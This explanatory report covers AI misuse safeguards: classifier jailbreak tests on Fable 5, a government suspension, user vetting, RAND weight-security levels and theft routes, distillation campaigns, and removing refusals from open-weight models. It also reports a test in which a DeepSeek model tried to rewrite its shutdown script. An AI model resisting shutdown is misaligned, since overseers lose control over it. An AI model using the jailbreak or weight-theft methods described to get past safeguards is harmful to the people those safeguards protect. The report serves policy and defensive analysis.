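The exemptions apply only to particular subjects. Glasswing partners received the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It also began to require that all traffic on models this capable be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

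### Tests of the safeguards

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be unbeatable, and hoped to detect any successful jailbreak before people used it widely. The worked misuse case allows a month for repairs, which would be too long here because a competent hacker might need only days.

Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but it could not reliably get a complete attack before launch. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

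A public bug bounty on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, drew about 100,000 attempts. None produced a universal jailbreak, but two defeated the safeguards on a single task. Anthropic estimates that participants spent around 1,000 hours, which is about 36 seconds per attempt, so most were probably quick. Participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

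Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back after a block and split a task into pieces, completed 73% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. This is the best evidence that the new safeguards were stronger, because the attacker and the tasks were the same for all three models. It does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a better attacker, such as the system that did better than human testers against the biological classifiers in October.

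### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported widespread frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries.

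The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

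The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Even so, the safeguards failed to block behaviour they were designed to block, though apparently without harm.

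### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests, and a minor jailbreak may unblock only the harmless requests within it. The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier model.

At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes the many people who never ask about security or biology, so the share was probably much higher for specialists. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Users soon posted examples, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as apparently "quite sensitive". Mowshowitz had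 triggered the classifiers only by asking Fable 5 about its own system card.

Anthropic changed what its safeguards allow in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, everyone may now use the model to look for flaws in source code. Less than three months earlier, much the same behaviour had led the government to suspend Fable 5. The new safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. They still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

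### Vetting users

Security professionals need many of the answers that the classifiers block. A penetration tester, for example, attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Anthropic had run its *Cyber Verification Program* for Opus and Sonnet models since the spring, and on 6 October it extended the programme to Mythos models. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the November version.

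| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

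Individuals must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. It must also check its employees' backgrounds and control the devices they use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government and is moving the Glasswing members into that tier. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data.

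In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the earlier version of the programme to the identity checks banks make before opening an account. The checks could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But the contractors who misused an API key reached Mythos Preview without any such approval.

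OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI gives vetted experts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI tightened access to the model at the end of April, two weeks after Anthropic's verification programme began. OpenAI offers approved users a specialised model, while Anthropic mainly relaxes the classifiers around a general one. Both approaches depend on knowing who the user is and trusting what they say about their work.

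### Whether vetted access favours large firms

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the project as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors miss, and Anthropic, a private developer, decides which companies get that access. Even under the October rules, a small testing firm without an accreditation or public credit needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

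One reply is that large companies maintain software that everyone uses, so a repair to a major browser also protects people who will never have access to Mythos. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) promised another $35 million in credits for similar work and argued that direct access to the model is much riskier than receiving a finished result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore lets customers scan their own code with Mythos without being able to give the model instructions. Partners are building Mythos into their products in the same way.

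These measures address the objection about safety better than the one about competition. Small organisations can benefit from repairs and finished products, but they still depend on the companies that supply these, and Claude Security is only available to customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan. The case for limiting access also weakens as similar abilities spread. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that advances in models anyone can download have already made the debate moot. If so, limiting access gave the early partners an advantage but delayed attackers for only a fairly short time.

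### Who controls the risk

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but pose very different risks of misuse because their safeguards differ. A rule based only on the capabilities of the weights would treat them alike. However, the company that sells the final product usually does not control these safeguards.

Suppose a small company sells a code editor that uses Fable 5. If a customer asks the editor for an exploit, Anthropic's classifiers block the request. The company can have Opus 4.8 answer instead, but it cannot turn the classifiers off or fix them when someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic can fix them for every product at once, as it did in June. This is a reason to place duties on the developer, though the suspension also showed that a single order to a developer can disrupt all its customers.

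Companies that build products on a model provide part of the protection against misuse through the design of those products. A tool that returns only a list of repairs is harder to misuse than one that accepts any instruction. Anthropic requires a verified company to get separate approval for each security product it offers to customers, and does not yet approve products that let users give instructions to the less restricted model.

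None of these safeguards would apply to stolen weights, and anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

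## RAND's security levels and the protection of model weights

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would escape its classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and could train away its refusals. Anthropic could not repair or recall the stolen copy, and the thief could pass it on to anyone.

The thief would also get an expensive product cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

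RAND counted one leak, or arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and no developer appears to have announced one since. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

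### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. These fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
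- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example through a less protected copy
- exploiting AI software, or copying a model through its answers
- eavesdropping, or reaching machines that have no network connection
- entering the building
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, threatening or planting an employee

Most of the 38 attacks have succeeded in the real world. The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it prevents. Eight attacks were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

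| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard cloud security, multifactor login, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, strong encryption in storage, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people, two independent layers of defence |
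| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physical separation, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network except for copies serving customers, eight independent layers |

RAND's independent layers are a demanding form of defence in depth, because each must hold even if all the others have failed. If one layer fails in testing, the whole system fails. Strength against one kind of attack also does not make up for weakness against another. For example, excellent software security does not protect the weights if an employee takes a bribe or someone forgets about a second copy of them.

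The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore more useful as goals than as predictions of what a given set of measures will withstand.

### The main controls

The simplest control is to give fewer people and machines access to the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. Some experts wanted a total in the low tens, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or impractical. The restrictions can also slow safety research. Popular tools for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally,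 need full access to the weights, so using them breaks RAND's rules.

Requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code prevents a dishonest employee, or a hacker using one employee's account, from changing it alone. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours, in case an attacker controls several employees' computers and tries to approve a change overnight. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would grant employees only temporary access to the weights, and only after they gave a reason, confirmed the request with a physical security device and got approval.

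Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but the computer must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses them inside a protected part of the chip, which is meant to stop even the machine's administrators from reading them. RAND specifies that the decryption key must never leave that part, that only approved code may run there, and that this code may output only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical tampering.

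Insider checks at SL3 include background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data from their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This figure supports making it easy to report a concern, but it does not measure how many innocent employees behave the same way.

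### How long a copy would take

A leading model's weights fill a very large file, so a thief inside the network needs time as well as access. In one of RAND's examples, the server holding the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

RAND also suggests a more flexible limit, under which each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month and at most 50 accounts have this quota. The table shows how long a thief would need under each limit. A thief may not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight. RAND adds that in some designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

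| What the thief takes | 400 kilobytes an hour | One account, 1 gigabyte a month | Fifty accounts, 1 gigabyte a month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (1,000 gigabytes) | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4-bit copy (250 gigabytes) | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 gigabytes) | 18 years | 5 years | 5 to 6 weeks |

An intruder who took over the account system could use all fifty researchers' quotas without their help and extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. RAND's example of a limit on total output is 1% of the model a year. A company therefore has to enforce a limit on the total as well as the individual quotas. RAND also advises setting limits as though the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

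At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection and is built into the hardware, for example by using a low-capacity cable. RAND's example is a limit of 5% of the model's size a year. For this model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of ordinary text, which is far too little for a popular chatbot. Such limits are much easier to apply to a research copy or an unreleased model than to one serving millions of people. This may help explain why some experts thought the limits would do little harm to legitimate use and others thought the harm would be severe.

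### Work on SL4 and SL5 since 2024

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for running trained models "can be built today with proven technologies", which qualifies RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. It uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and formal methods, which verify mathematically how a component behaves. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response. They would protect a finished model in use, but a company also has to protect its weights during training and research, when staff need more flexible access.

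Other groups are trying to turn the levels into standards. RAND presented its lists of measures as a rough guide, so it is hard for an auditor to judge whether a company complies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers are working on a technical plan and standard for SL5. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on this work and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST has also published a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links to the Trump administration's call for technical standards.

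In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI will strengthen attackers with fewer resources. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that individual criminals and a politically motivated hacker had used AI to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, so measures that would have stopped a criminal group then may no longer be enough.

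A rival may also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale. Limits on outgoing data are much less useful for protecting this knowledge than for protecting weights, because an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

### What companies claim

EU law now requires providers of the most capable models to secure them, but most of what outsiders know about weight security comes from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named the attackers each of its standards was meant to stop, so the standards can be compared with RAND's levels. ASL-2 security, meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, resembles SL2. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that use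 broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with resources similar to a state's. ASL-3 is close to SL3 except in its treatment of insiders.

Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's coverage of insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 still covers employees without such access. The excluded insiders are those best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

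The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also judged that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk significantly. A jailbreak is plausibly more likely than theft, but a single employee who put the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and Anthropic could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak.

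Anthropic's current policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers whose models pass the threshold for either new types of chemical or biological weapon or automated research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. Anthropic does promise ambitious security research at the automated research threshold, which could help it reach SL4 but does not guarantee that it will.

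OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made less specific statements, and neither establishes which attackers the company could stop today. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". The weight security levels in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework are recommendations to the whole field, like Anthropic's SL4 recommendation.

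### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without permission by opening accounts, sending millions of requests and saving the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic reported further activity by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the minimum numbers from both disclosures.

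| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
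| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |

The September report also names SenseTime, which bought saved conversations from data sellers. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of extracting Claude responses in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the two numbers cannot simply be added.

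Other American developers have made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google said the same month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property.

Anthropic identified the companies from evidence such as internet addresses and account data, most of which outsiders cannot check. It competes with these companies and favours export controls on the chips they need, so it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers. The counts also do not measure how much the copies improved. Some of the exchanges were requests for Claude to grade or clean up training data.

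Weight security does not stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the developer sells to customers and the weights never leave the developer's servers. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks and recommends limiting each account's use and monitoring for unusual patterns. But a company can stay under a per-account limit by using thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 a day per account, which an ordinary business running an automated program could also reach.

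A distilled model imitates the original, so a thief would gain more by stealing the actual weights, but the imitation can still be dangerous. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects. The original model's safeguards also do not carry over to the copy.

Developers have to defend against distillation in the service that gives users access to the model. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts under common control, blocks requests that its classifiers identify as part of a campaign, and asks some suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, because the full text is especially valuable for training another model. Ordinary safeguards against misuse can also help. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the cybersecurity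 safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

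## Open-weight models and the safeguards that survive release

Users who download an open-weight model get the model itself, with the developer's permission, rather than an imitation trained on its answers. They can run it without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and study its internal workings, which some safety research requires. But publishing the weights removes the developer's control over the model as completely as theft would.

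### What a release removes

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans all run on the developer's service, so they do not come with a downloaded model. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these losses are permanent. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy was eventually removed, but other copies still circulate.

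Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model in late November 2026 with and without the provider's guardrails. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without them and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The guardrails are part of the provider's service, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights gets the model without them.

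Refusal training stays in the weights, but retraining removes it cheaply. Most users would not have to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else. Retraining on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. The largest models have some protection because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

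Before release, a developer can still try to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, or decide not to publish the weights. To decide whether to publish, it needs to know how dangerous the model could become after someone else retrains it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested the version they were about to publish, for example by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

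The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to improve one copy's skill in biology and another's in hacking. They did not publish either copy.

For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get from the model with jailbreaks.

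| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

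The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI considered before the release. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. These findings contributed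 to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added to the danger from other open-weight models, because the researchers did not retrain those models. But they may have underestimated the worst case, since their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better methods.

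OpenAI removed some hazardous biology texts from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This suggests the reduction made little difference.

### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep documents that were probably harmless, and removed only 5% of the documents in that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as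 training the model.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general ability, including common sense and reading comprehension.

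The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The models answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood retraining together with supplied information. The researchers note that a person could look up easily found information without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person cannot understand or apply what they find.

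Filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems less useful against general tendencies, such as producing toxic language. It is probably less useful against hacking too, because hacking draws on general coding skill.

### The cost of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much retraining, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would now cost less than $100.

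That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable texts to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think these texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The original developers of the test they used spent more than $200,000 on its questions and accompanying texts. The filter's main protection may therefore be the difficulty of assembling good data, and nobody knows how good the data has to be.

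Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filter had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones.

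However, retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance on the two main tasks. Retraining the largest model cost up to about $80 in computing and took three to six times as much computation as retraining a model about a fifth of its size, so the protection grew with scale but remained cheap to undo.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppressing medical knowledge during training had a greater advantage over filtering alone in larger models. The advantage was threefold at 113 million weights and twentyfold at 1 billion. Even the larger model needed only 2.1 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered one on medical text. With longer retraining, the suppressed models did about as well on medical questions as models trained with a finer filter that removes individual words instead of whole documents.

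Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this finer kind of filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but consider it safer than relying on protections added after training. They suggest that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. These models would have different weights, unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a thief who stole the public model would not also get the fully capable one.

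Protections added after training remain weak. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods of removing knowledge. They also warn that tests can make these methods look more durable than they are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful retraining as an unsolved problem.

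### Tests of the leading Chinese models

The best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use such models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

Government testers have mostly examined these models' hacking abilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It concluded that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps without help.

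Refusals barely affected the tests. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance.

The size of the gap depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in overall ability (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits but scored only 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals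 in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight, did much better on a different test. On 8 December AISI reported that it had matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model took over the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better.

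Kimi never refused, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or alter it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

Within six months of Mythos 5's restricted launch, a model that matched it on these tests was available to everyone. This supports Uren's view that open-weight models have made the debate over access moot. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

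These tests of hacking do not show how large the gap is in biology.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI relied partly on this idea when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits without stopping an attacker. Bengio and colleagues say considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

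The result depends on what counts as available. A closed model may have a dangerous ability that its classifiers and vetting keep most people from using. An open-weight model with the same test score then adds no new ability, but gives many more people access to it. For example, comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 as though anyone could use both would make Kimi K3.1 Pro's release look less significant than it was.

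A more serious weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release adds 3 points, which its developer regards as negligible. After ten releases the best model scores 70, although every developer correctly reported that its own model added little. Bengio and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" scenario and argue that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of small advances could reach OpenAI's High or Critical level.

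A fixed limit does not fully rebut the case for release, because one developer achieves little by withholding a model if another publishes an equally dangerous one. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause. The marginal argument can therefore be right about the effect of a single release and still be a poor rule for all developers to follow.

### DeepSeek's and Z.AI's release rules

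DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, combines moving baselines with fixed limits. The company will approve downloadable weights separately from its hosted service, and will test a model without the service's guardrails before publishing the weights. It compares the model with others on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | Ability in a given area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
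|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines" (outcomes DeepSeek considers unacceptable), protective measures, approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

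The results of both comparisons change as the industry advances. Once any company publishes a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that would have been in L2 can fall into L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. Of the policy's provisions, only the red lines could stop a gradual rise in danger, so how DeepSeek applies them matters more than the tiers.

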